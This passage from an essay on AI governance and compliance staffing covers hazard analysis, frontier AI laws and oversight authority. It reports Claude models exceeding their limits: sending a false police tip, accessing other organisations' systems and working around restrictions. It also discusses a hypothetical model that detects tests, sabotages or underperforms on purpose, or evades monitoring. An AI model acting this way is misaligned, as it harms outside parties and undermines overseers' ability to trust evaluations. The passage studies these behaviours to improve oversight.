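An invented example can illustrate the difference between the methods but cannot measure it. The gap would have been smaller with a more imaginative privacy officer or a hurried engineering team. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older engineering methods did, plus many others, often involving software. But they are promoting their own method, and the comparisons did not include questionnaires.

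The four ways a command can be unsafe are themselves a kind of checklist, but they apply to any command, so a team can use them on a new kind of system. Most items on an ordinary checklist come from problems with earlier systems.

The method still depends on the diagram. If nobody remembers that the agent can reset passwords, nobody will consider what happens when it resets one for the wrong person. People can also treat a hazard analysis as paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod, where BAE Systems' list of hazards was supposed to come from this kind of work. And the analysis takes several people much longer than an afternoon, so a company would probably have to save it for agents that can change something important. A privacy officer could run the meetings, but she would need an engineer there who knows what a merge does to the database.

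Frontier developers have a further difficulty because they cannot be sure of listing everything a new model can do. The dental software company can list every command its agent can give, because its engineers created the list.

### Anthropic's report on its own models

A recent case from a frontier developer may show how these tools would perform outside an invented example. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have done on outside websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In various cases, the models ran commands on other organisations' servers, reached data that required a token or a fee, got around limits on their own web access, or submitted sensitive forms. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

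In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying that it might have information. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a perpetrator (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

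Anthropic had given the model a list of prohibited actions, including logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model left the name and contact fields empty, so it arguably complied with the whole list.

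A form could have revealed this gap. Before the task began, a reviewer with no knowledge of machine learning could have asked what the model might send to people outside the company, and who would receive it. Nobody would have known, because the webpages were random. That should have been enough reason to block all submissions or use copies of webpages instead of live ones.

But adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions might not have been enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand.

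A form might also have helped with some earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Compliance staff often write questions to prevent this kind of confusion, such as who must disconnect the environment and who has confirmed that it is offline. But everyone involved may have believed that it was offline, in which case they would have confidently given the wrong answer. A reviewer would have needed proof, such as a record of a failed attempt to load an outside webpage from inside the environment.

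The cases in which models worked around a restriction are much harder to catch in advance. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete a task finds a way around the obstacle instead of stopping. An assessment could include a question about what the agent does when something blocks it. Before these incidents, many engineers would probably have answered that it stops and reports an error, and would have had no reason to doubt this until somebody looked at what the models had done.

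Looking for safety risks is a large job. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task, and found three of the break-ins, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, the outside testing organisation, and then found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. Reading those at one a minute would take a person more than 70 working years.

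That larger search found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins, and Anthropic published the result on 9 September. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September but considers it much less severe, so the two findings are compatible. But people who search logs have to decide what to search for, and they can leave something out just as people who write checklists can.

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detection took 72 days, nearly all of the delay. Anthropic told the police nine or ten days later, on 7 October by their account or 8 October by its own. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that it did so once its technical review was complete. A privacy officer used to the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches might have shortened those nine or ten days, but she could have done little about the first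 72 unless somebody had been checking the logs.

### Rewriting the form after an incident

Defenders of impact assessments can reply that a company can fix an incomplete form. Once one agent has sent a false tip, every company can add a question about what its agents might send to outsiders. Compliance staff are good at this because they already turn failures into new rules and enforce them. The reply is fairly convincing for deployers, whose agents will often repeat mistakes that agents at other companies have already made.

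It only works if somebody notices the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, and few deployers have comparable tools or staff. At the dental software company, a receptionist who finds that twins are sharing a record may correct it by hand and tell nobody. An easy way to report small mistakes would help, and compliance departments already run hotlines that could take such reports.

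Whoever rewrites the form also has to work out what the incident has in common with others. Asking what an agent can send or change outside the company, and who would be affected, covers the false tip and many other possibilities, whereas asking whether it can contact the police would prevent very little. Choosing the right question requires understanding why the incident happened, which can take time. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content when it wrote the tip and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view of these cases "may change with further analysis".

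Adding a question to an assessment doesn't cover agents that passed the old version, so somebody has to find those agents and review them again. People can fail to do this even after a clear warning. A hot-air duct burst on one Nimrod in 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted people to the danger that destroyed another two years later.

Companies also need to hear about each other's incidents in enough detail to learn from them. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations affected and left out some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was reasonable, but it leaves other companies with less to put in their own assessments. A form that gains a question after every incident will also eventually become so long that people copy their answers from the previous project, so somebody needs the authority to delete questions as well as add them.

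Even a well-revised assessment mainly protects against incidents that resemble earlier ones. Anthropic has built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in its October report. It has also built a program that detects attempts to escape a test environment, stops the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But the company did not consider these tools sufficient, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

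The first incident also has to be small enough for people to learn from it. The false tip did little damage, and the dental software company can restore the twins' records if it has kept the originals. If a frontier developer's model gave someone effective help with a biological weapon, many people could die before anyone could add a question to the form.

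## How much technical knowledge the work takes

Once a company finds a hazard, someone has to judge how serious it is. At the dental software company, this may take some arithmetic and a conversation with a receptionist. At a frontier developer, it can mean deciding whether test results show that a new model could help someone build a weapon. The IAPP's certificate in AI governance, the AIGP, covers much of what a deployer's compliance officer needs but little of what a frontier developer needs.

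### What the AIGP exam covers

The certificate does not take long to earn. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of study, less than a working week, though some candidates will need more and others fewer. The exam has 100 questions and lasts three hours, according to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*.

The IAPP bases the questions on an outline called the body of knowledge, which it condensed from seven domains to four in February 2025. The current version, 2.1, took effect in February 2026. The four domains cover the foundations of AI governance; the laws, standards and frameworks that apply to AI; governing AI development; and governing AI deployment and use. Each domain accounts for roughly 16 to 25 questions, with slightly more on development and deployment.

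According to the outline, most questions test whether candidates can remember and understand the material, or apply and analyse it. These are levels on a scale that teachers often use to describe how demanding a question is. The next level up is "evaluate", which means making a judgement and defending it. At the lower levels, candidates might have to define red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or pick which of four companies should do some. An "evaluate" question might give them a red team's report and have them decide whether the company should release the model. The labels are fairly loose, but judging how serious a risk is belongs mostly at the "evaluate" level.

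The outline does include some AI safety. It mentions misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and lists red teaming, audits and security testing among the ways to check a system. Candidates also learn that a company needs a policy and controls for shutting a system down. Someone who knows this can ask an engineer whether a red team has tested a model and who can switch it off.

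They would have more trouble interpreting the answers. The outline doesn't cover capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It also leaves out how to interpret a capability evaluation. A certificate holder might therefore know that a model needs testing for dangerous abilities but not whether a score of 60% on a biology test is alarming.

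This is a reasonable choice for an exam that mostly serves people at ordinary companies. Very few organisations train models that could come near such a threshold, and a longer syllabus on the subject would be useless to almost everyone else. Many certificate holders also have other training, so the outline shows only the minimum an employer can assume. The choice becomes a problem if a frontier developer, or a regulator checking on one, treats the certificate as evidence that someone can judge a model's dangers.

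### The rules for frontier developers

Frontier developers now have legal duties that show fairly well what the job involves. The most important rules come from California, New York and the European Union.

California's law, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must come from the model doing certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human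 oversight, or evading its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but has not yet taken effect. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by that date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Developers must also renew a disclosure statement every two years and help pay for the office that regulates them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

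In the EU, developers can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code drafted for the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

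| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

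Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is the source for the New York penalties, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) is the source for the European ones. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline matches the GDPR's for data breaches.

### Sorting the duties

Most of these duties have a part that a good compliance officer could do and a part that needs someone who understands the model. The following table combines the main duties under SB 53 and the EU code:

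| Duty | Compliance work | Technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, and explain any major change publicly within 30 days | Choose the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous |
| Risk assessment before release | Confirm that it happened and publish a summary | Decide whether the model has reached that level |
| Safeguards | Record which ones the company has put in place | Decide whether they are strong enough |
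| Outside testing | Arrange contracts and enough time before release | Judge whether the testers ran the right tests |
| Serious incidents | Report on time and keep the records | Work out what happened and whether it counts |
| Employees' concerns | Run an anonymous channel and send monthly updates | Decide whether the concern is correct |

The compliance work in this table is substantial. The EU code alone requires companies to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, keep a log of changes, and review the framework at least every 12 months. After a serious incident, they must send further reports every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final one within 60 days after that. An engineer trying to fix a dangerous model could easily forget one of these deadlines.

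Law firms advising developers also concentrate on this work. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues recommend five steps for complying with SB 53 in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. A company should check whether the law applies, draft a framework, set up incident reporting, update its personnel policies and follow new laws in other states. Lawyers and personnel staff could do nearly all of this, but they would need help with the framework, because it has to describe how the company will decide whether a model is dangerous.

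California and the EU both leave companies to set their own risk thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set them and how they review whether their safeguards are adequate. The EU code requires companies to justify the level of risk they consider acceptable and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. A compliance officer would notice if this estimate were missing, but would have little idea whether an estimate of, say, nine to fifteen months was reasonable.

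Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking the promises in its published framework. Checking that it keeps them is an important job for compliance staff, but how well they can do it depends on the wording. Anyone can check the dates if a framework promises a cyberattack test every three months, but only a specialist can tell whether a company has kept a promise of "adequate safeguards". A precise framework therefore lets a much wider range of people hold the company to it, but it also makes violations easier to prove, so a cautious lawyer may prefer vague wording.

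Some duties that look administrative also require technical knowledge. For example, a company has to know whether SB 53 applies to it. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the law's limit, and later uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. The law counts both, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the company over the limit. A compliance officer who did not know that developers keep training a model after the first run might not ask for the second number.

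Meeting incident deadlines also takes technical knowledge. SB 53 requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a log showed that a model had deleted a file recording its own actions, an engineer would have to work out whether the model was hiding something or clearing disk space, and whether the behaviour made a catastrophe more likely. A compliance officer can make sure that the engineer reviews the log in time and writes down a conclusion, but she would probably have to accept the engineer's judgment.

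Under the EU code, this work needs more than administrators. The code requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must receive enough staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Privacy offices have rarely needed a share of the company's computing power, but risk staff at a frontier developer need one because some of them have to run tests on the model.

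### Who can check the technical judgements

SB 53 mostly leaves the technical judgements to the developers. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Companies must then disclose their evidence so the government can check it, which only works if somebody in government can understand it. The California attorney general's office seems to have recognised this, because in 2026 it advertised for both a technical adviser and a lawyer to work on enforcing the law.

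Europe has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts much more than the usual government salary and sends recruiters to California. Yet they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If governments need this many specialists to supervise so few developers, compliance staff are unlikely to learn the developers' side of the work in a short course.

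Independent testers could fill part of the gap. The EU code requires companies to have qualified outsiders evaluate each new model, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is exempt, but deciding whether a model qualifies is itself a technical judgement. SB 53 is weaker. A large developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved, so it could probably comply by reporting that they did very little. New York's legislators removed a requirement for outside auditors before the RAISE Act became law.

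California may soon go further. In November 2026 its government published recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the recommendations become law, compliance staff would have more to organise, and companies would have less freedom to decide that a model is safe enough. The state has already passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, but it will still have to find people with the skills to do the work.

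### A model that suspects a test

Even a test that a model passes can be hard to interpret. Suppose a frontier developer wants to know whether its new model would sabotage software while working unsupervised. The testers write 1,000 coding tasks, each with an opportunity to insert a hidden flaw, and the model never inserts one.

By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in a number of independent trials, its true rate is probably below three divided by that number. Here, that limit is 0.3%. This looks like strong evidence, but the calculation assumes that the model behaves in the tests as it would in real work.

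The testers then read the model's written reasoning from the tasks. In 400 of the 1,000 tasks, the reasoning mentioned that this might be a test. That alone might have led the model to behave well, so the testers set those 400 aside. The model sabotaged none of the remaining 600, which puts the upper limit on its sabotage rate at 0.5%. This seems only slightly worse than the limit based on all 1,000 tasks.

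It could be much worse, though, because the 400 tasks were probably not a random selection. An obvious opportunity for sabotage might make a model suspicious, so the 600 tasks that seemed real to it may be the ones where sabotage was difficult or pointless. Its good behaviour in those tasks would then show very little. The model may also have been suspicious in some of the 600 without writing this down.

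The testers have several ways to learn more, but all have weaknesses. They could base new tasks on records of real work, although a capable model may still detect small differences. They could look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal calculations and try to suppress them, but this might also change other behaviour. Or they could release the model to a few users and watch it closely, which would expose those users to some risk. Somebody has to judge, without a formula, whether the combined evidence is good enough.

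A compliance officer could truthfully record that the company had run all 1,000 tests and that the model had passed, and still mislead the executives who approve the release. She would need to know that it matters whether a model suspects it is being tested before she could ask how often that happened. The AIGP could teach this in an hour, and it would be useful at a frontier developer, but it would not enable her to decide how much to count the 400 tasks in which the model was suspicious.

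A compliance officer with little technical knowledge could still improve the decision to release a model by asking the testers, before they begin, to write down what they would do if the model often seemed to suspect it was being tested. They might agree that if it voiced suspicion in more than 10% of tasks, they would design new tasks before drawing any conclusion. Executives who want to release the model on schedule would then find it harder to explain the problem away. Choosing the 10% requires technical knowledge, but getting people to commit to a number and checking that they keep to it is ordinary compliance work.

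The same problem affects tests of what a model can do. If a model gets a low score on a test of cyberattack skills, it may lack the skills, or it may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose. A company that mistakes a deliberate low score for a lack of skill could wrongly decide that the model is below a threshold.

A model that deliberately fails a test could also raise a legal question. SB 53 does not count deception as an incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A test of cyberattack skills has a different purpose, so deliberately failing it might count as an incident if the model did so to get around the developer's controls and the failure showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer can spot this question in the law, but someone else would first have to establish that the model failed deliberately.

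These judgements require technical knowledge, but it does not guarantee good ones. A research lead eager to release the model may still interpret the 400 tasks too generously.

### Who does this work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic assigns compliance and model safety to different people. Its advert for a compliance governance lead places the role in its Integrity & Compliance function, which also has leads for privacy, regulatory programmes and corporate compliance. The new hire will choose the software that tracks risks and controls, answer compliance questions from customers and investors, and prepare reports for senior management and internal audit. Anthropic also wants someone who can turn legal requirements into procedures that its engineers "will actually adopt".

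Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, explains how the company manages extreme risks from its models. Under the version adopted in October 2024, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic made Jared Kaplan the officer. He is a company founder and theoretical physicist who had worked on AI research for years. A conventional compliance officer could have kept track of the reports, but would have found it much harder to challenge the researchers' conclusions.

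Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other regulations. The company said its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law. Compliance staff could not manage the compliance framework alone, because it also describes how Anthropic tests models for dangerous abilities and responds to the results.

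OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and made recommendations. The company's leadership made the final decisions, and a board committee oversaw them. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it asked for deep technical expertise in a field such as machine learning, AI safety or security.

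These documents show how the companies describe their jobs, which may differ from how they make decisions in practice. But both companies have given safety judgements to technical people, despite strong commercial reasons not to use scarce researchers for work that cheaper staff could do.

Compliance staff could still catch some failures that specialists overlook. In October 2026 METR reported that some of OpenAI's training runs had gone unmonitored. A controls tester might also have found this gap by comparing a list of all training runs with a list of the monitored ones. The tester would need access to both lists and would need to know that training runs require monitoring as well as finished models. Once somebody had explained this, the comparison would be much like checking 25 contracts for missing approvals.

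### How much a deployer needs

Deployers have far fewer duties of this kind. SB 53 and the EU safety chapter apply to companies that develop models, so a company that only buys access to one does not have to set capability thresholds or assess catastrophic risks. Since August 2026, EU law has required deployers to tell people about certain uses of AI, such as systems that analyse shoppers' emotions, and to label deepfakes, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). From 2 December 2027, stricter rules for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, will require deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

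A privacy officer could handle the disclosure duties with little technical help. She would need to know which systems analyse emotions or generate content for the public, and she could find most of this in an inventory of AI systems. SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it, so she can check whether her company's plans fit them.

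It is harder to say how much the officer needs to know to judge a safety risk. At the dental software company, the hazard analysis found that the agent might merge two patients' records. To judge how serious that is, she needs to know what could happen to a patient, how many patients it could affect and whether the company could undo it. A dentist can tell her that a missing penicillin allergy could kill someone. If practices do not have to approve each merge, an agent limited to 20 merges an hour could still make 280 wrong ones between six in the evening and eight the next morning. The company keeps the original records for 30 days, so it can undo any wrong merge that somebody notices in that time.

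None of this requires machine learning. Knowing how a dental practice works is probably more useful here than knowing how the model works.

She does need some basic statistics, because suppliers' demonstrations can be persuasive. Suppose the agent handles 50 sample tickets without a mistake. By the same rule of thumb as before, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%, which would mean up to 24 mistakes a day on 400 tickets. Even that limit holds only if the sample resembles real tickets, and a supplier may well have chosen easy ones. An officer who knew this would ask for a larger sample that included some of last month's most confusing tickets.

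She also has to understand a few ways agents differ from ordinary software. An agent may handle the same request differently on two occasions, so one successful trial proves little. It may ignore an instruction, as the one at PocketOS did. The supplier may also update the model, and the old test results may then no longer apply. A few days of training could cover these points, preferably with an engineer who can demonstrate them on the company's own systems.

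For anything more technical, the compliance officer could borrow an engineer. The engineer would read the agent's permissions, try to make it merge the wrong records in a copy of the database, and show her the result. This might take a few days for each important agent, which even a small software company could probably spare. A company with no engineers would have to pay an outsider or choose an agent that cannot change anything important.

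Some deployers need more expertise than this. A company that retrains a model on its own data can change the model's behaviour in ways the original developer never tested. For example, when researchers tuned models to sound warmer, the models became less accurate. A hospital that uses AI to suggest treatments needs clinicians who can recognise a dangerous answer and someone who can design a proper trial. A company that gives an agent control over its servers needs a security engineer involved throughout. In such cases, a compliance officer most needs to know that she should not approve the system by herself.

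## Whether compliance staff can stop or change a product

A compliance officer who rightly refuses to approve a system has not made anyone safer if the company launches it anyway. Officers need authority as well as knowledge to change a company's decision, and their job title gives them little authority.

### What authority consists of

Suppose the privacy officer at the dental software company has read the hazard analysis and wants practices to approve every merge of two patients' records. The engineers need three more weeks to build this, but the head of product has promised customers the agent on Monday. Whether she can delay the launch depends mainly on five things:

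- **A required sign-off.** The agent cannot launch without her approval. This works best when software enforces it, for example if the security team issues the agent's login to the live database only once her approval is on file.
- **A reporting line outside the product team.** If she works for the head of product, she is arguing with the person who sets her bonus.
- **Protection from dismissal.** This has to cover quieter punishments too, such as a missed promotion.
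- **A budget.** She may need to pay an outside tester if she doubts what the engineers tell her.
- **Access to information.** She has to hear about the agent early and see the test results themselves, because a summary may leave out the failures.

If one of these is missing, the others can be much less useful. An officer with a veto who first hears about the agent on Friday afternoon will probably approve it, because she has no time to find a good reason to refuse. She also needs some power after the launch. If the agent starts merging the wrong records at midnight, whoever is on call must be able to switch it off without first finding an executive.

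An officer can also have too much power. Delays do her little harm, so she may block useful products for weak reasons, and product teams may respond by hiding projects from her. One compromise is to let a senior executive overrule her in writing. The product can still launch, but the executive cannot later deny having been warned of the danger.

### Data protection officers

EU law gives data protection officers several of these powers. Article 37 of the GDPR requires public bodies to appoint an officer, and also companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as health records. Article 38 sets out the officer's position in the organisation, and Article 39 lists the officer's tasks, which include advising, monitoring compliance and dealing with the regulator.

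| Part of authority | What the GDPR gives the officer |
|---|---|
| Required sign-off | None. The company must seek her advice on an impact assessment but may reject it |
| Reporting line | She reports directly to the highest level of management, and nobody may instruct her on how to do her tasks |
| Protection from dismissal | The company may not dismiss or penalise her for doing her tasks |
| Budget | The company must give her the resources she needs, including to keep her knowledge up to date |
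| Access to information | The company must involve her early in all data protection matters and give her access to the data and to the operations that use it |

The data protection officer lacks a veto for a good reason. Article 38 forbids the company to give her other duties that create a conflict of interest, and if she decided which systems could launch, she would later have to check her own decisions. Giving her the power to approve AI systems may therefore make her less independent.

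She has another way to delay a launch. If an impact assessment shows a high risk that nobody has found a way to reduce, the organisation responsible for the data must consult the regulator before starting the project, and the regulator can forbid it. For the dental agent, the practices have this duty, so the officer would have to warn them.

These powers cover only personal data. They would apply if a product merged two patients' records. But if the officer objected to a coding agent because it might delete the company's source code, she would be acting outside her tasks under Article 39, and the company could argue that the law did not protect her.

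In 2023, data protection authorities investigated whether data protection officers had the position and resources that the law requires, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, announced the results in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Twenty-five authorities took part and received more than 17,000 replies from officers and organisations.

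Most officers said they had the necessary skills, clear tasks and enough resources, and that nobody told them how to do their work. They also said their organisations consulted them in most cases and followed their opinions "quite well". But the Board concluded that too many officers were not in this position. Some lacked resources, expertise, independence or access to senior management, and some organisations had not appointed an officer even though the law required one.

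This is fairly encouraging evidence that compliance staff can influence decisions, but it relies on officers' own accounts, and officers cannot count projects that nobody told them about. The answers also do not separate advice that is easy to follow from advice that would disrupt the company's plans. Suppose an officer gives 100 pieces of advice in a year and the company follows 95 of them. If those 95 were about the wording of privacy notices and the other five were about delaying a launch, she would have a 95% success rate without having delayed any launch. A more useful survey would ask officers what happened the last time their advice would have delayed a launch by a month.

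### What AI laws offer

The main AI rules in California and Europe give AI governance staff some of this protection. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This makes reporting safer, but it does not give anyone sign-off authority, a budget or a direct line to the board. The EU code of practice covers resources and information for the people responsible for systemic risk.

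The most relevant rule for deployers is the EU AI Act's coming requirement that the people overseeing high-risk systems have the necessary authority. The requirement does not specify who these people report to or protect them from dismissal, and it would probably not apply to the dental agent.

None of these rules creates an AI officer with protections like those of a data protection officer. An AI governance lead who is not also a data protection officer therefore depends largely on ordinary employment law and on how much her chief executive values her advice.

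### Boeing's employees at the aviation regulator

Aviation requires sign-off from some company employees, who have far more technical knowledge than most compliance staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to fully review new Boeing designs, so it relies on Boeing employees to do much of the work, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Boeing pays these "authorized representatives," but they act for the FAA.

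Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor and that most pilots did not know the software existed.

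Some of the representatives knew about parts of the problem years earlier. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this result, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, a representative agreed with a decision not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that emphasising it would raise costs and lead to more certification and training requirements.

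In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not address the concerns properly, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

The representatives may have kept quiet partly because they were afraid. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The project's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing later gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. But some representatives may have thought they had done their job. The committee acknowledges that not every failure to inform the FAA broke the agency's rules, so a representative could follow the procedure and still withhold an important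 danger from the regulator.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after the crashes, when it was much easier to tell which warnings had mattered, but they had a great deal of evidence, including an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They also found that telling the FAA might not have been enough, because FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, as in a dispute about lightning protection on the 787.

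### Protecting the people who sign

Boeing and the government have since tried to make the representatives more independent. In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over its treatment of staff in this role. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020) reports allegations that managers harassed employees to make them inspect aircraft faster and threatened to replace them. The managers also allegedly refused to interview a well-qualified colleague for a promotion after that person reported undue pressure.

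US law now makes it illegal for supervisors at companies like Boeing to interfere with employees' work for the FAA, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning employees other duties that conflict with that work. Supervisors who interfere can be fined personally. The company must investigate reports of interference and send the results to the FAA. A similar law for AI could make a head of product personally liable for threatening the person who approves releases.

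Boeing also changed how it managed the unit, which had grown to more than 1,000 people when an expert panel required by Congress reviewed it. The panel's February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, drew on over 250 interviews. It found fewer opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that help decide who is put on unpaid leave. Some employees told the panel that they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

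This kind of retaliation is hard to prove because a manager who gives an employee a 2% raise instead of the expected 4% can blame the budget, whereas a manager has to give a reason for dismissing someone. The panel also learned that managers might investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain. Many employees distrusted the company's anonymous reporting system and preferred to tell their manager about problems, which helps little if the manager is causing them.

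In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. A year later, the FAA (2025) described another case of pressure, in which a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed one of its members to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards. The agency proposed fines of about $3.1 million, less than the price of one 737, for this and hundreds of other violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

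The case is discouraging because it happened after Boeing had restructured the unit. But it also shows that a required signature is worth having, since nobody would have pressured an employee whose approval was optional.

Like Boeing's representatives, safety staff at a frontier developer understand the technology but work for the company that wants to release the model. That company often pays them partly in shares. A board committee could set the pay of whoever approves releases, so product executives could not quietly reduce it.

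### Uber's missing safety manager

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risk of tests on public roads, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The head of operations had the duties of a safety manager, and so would have had to challenge his or her own department.

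The unit already had much of the information it needed. Its test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, sometimes encountered pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and were trained for this. But the engineers had not designed the software to account for such pedestrians. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. The unit had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the Volvo system's radar might have interfered with Uber's.

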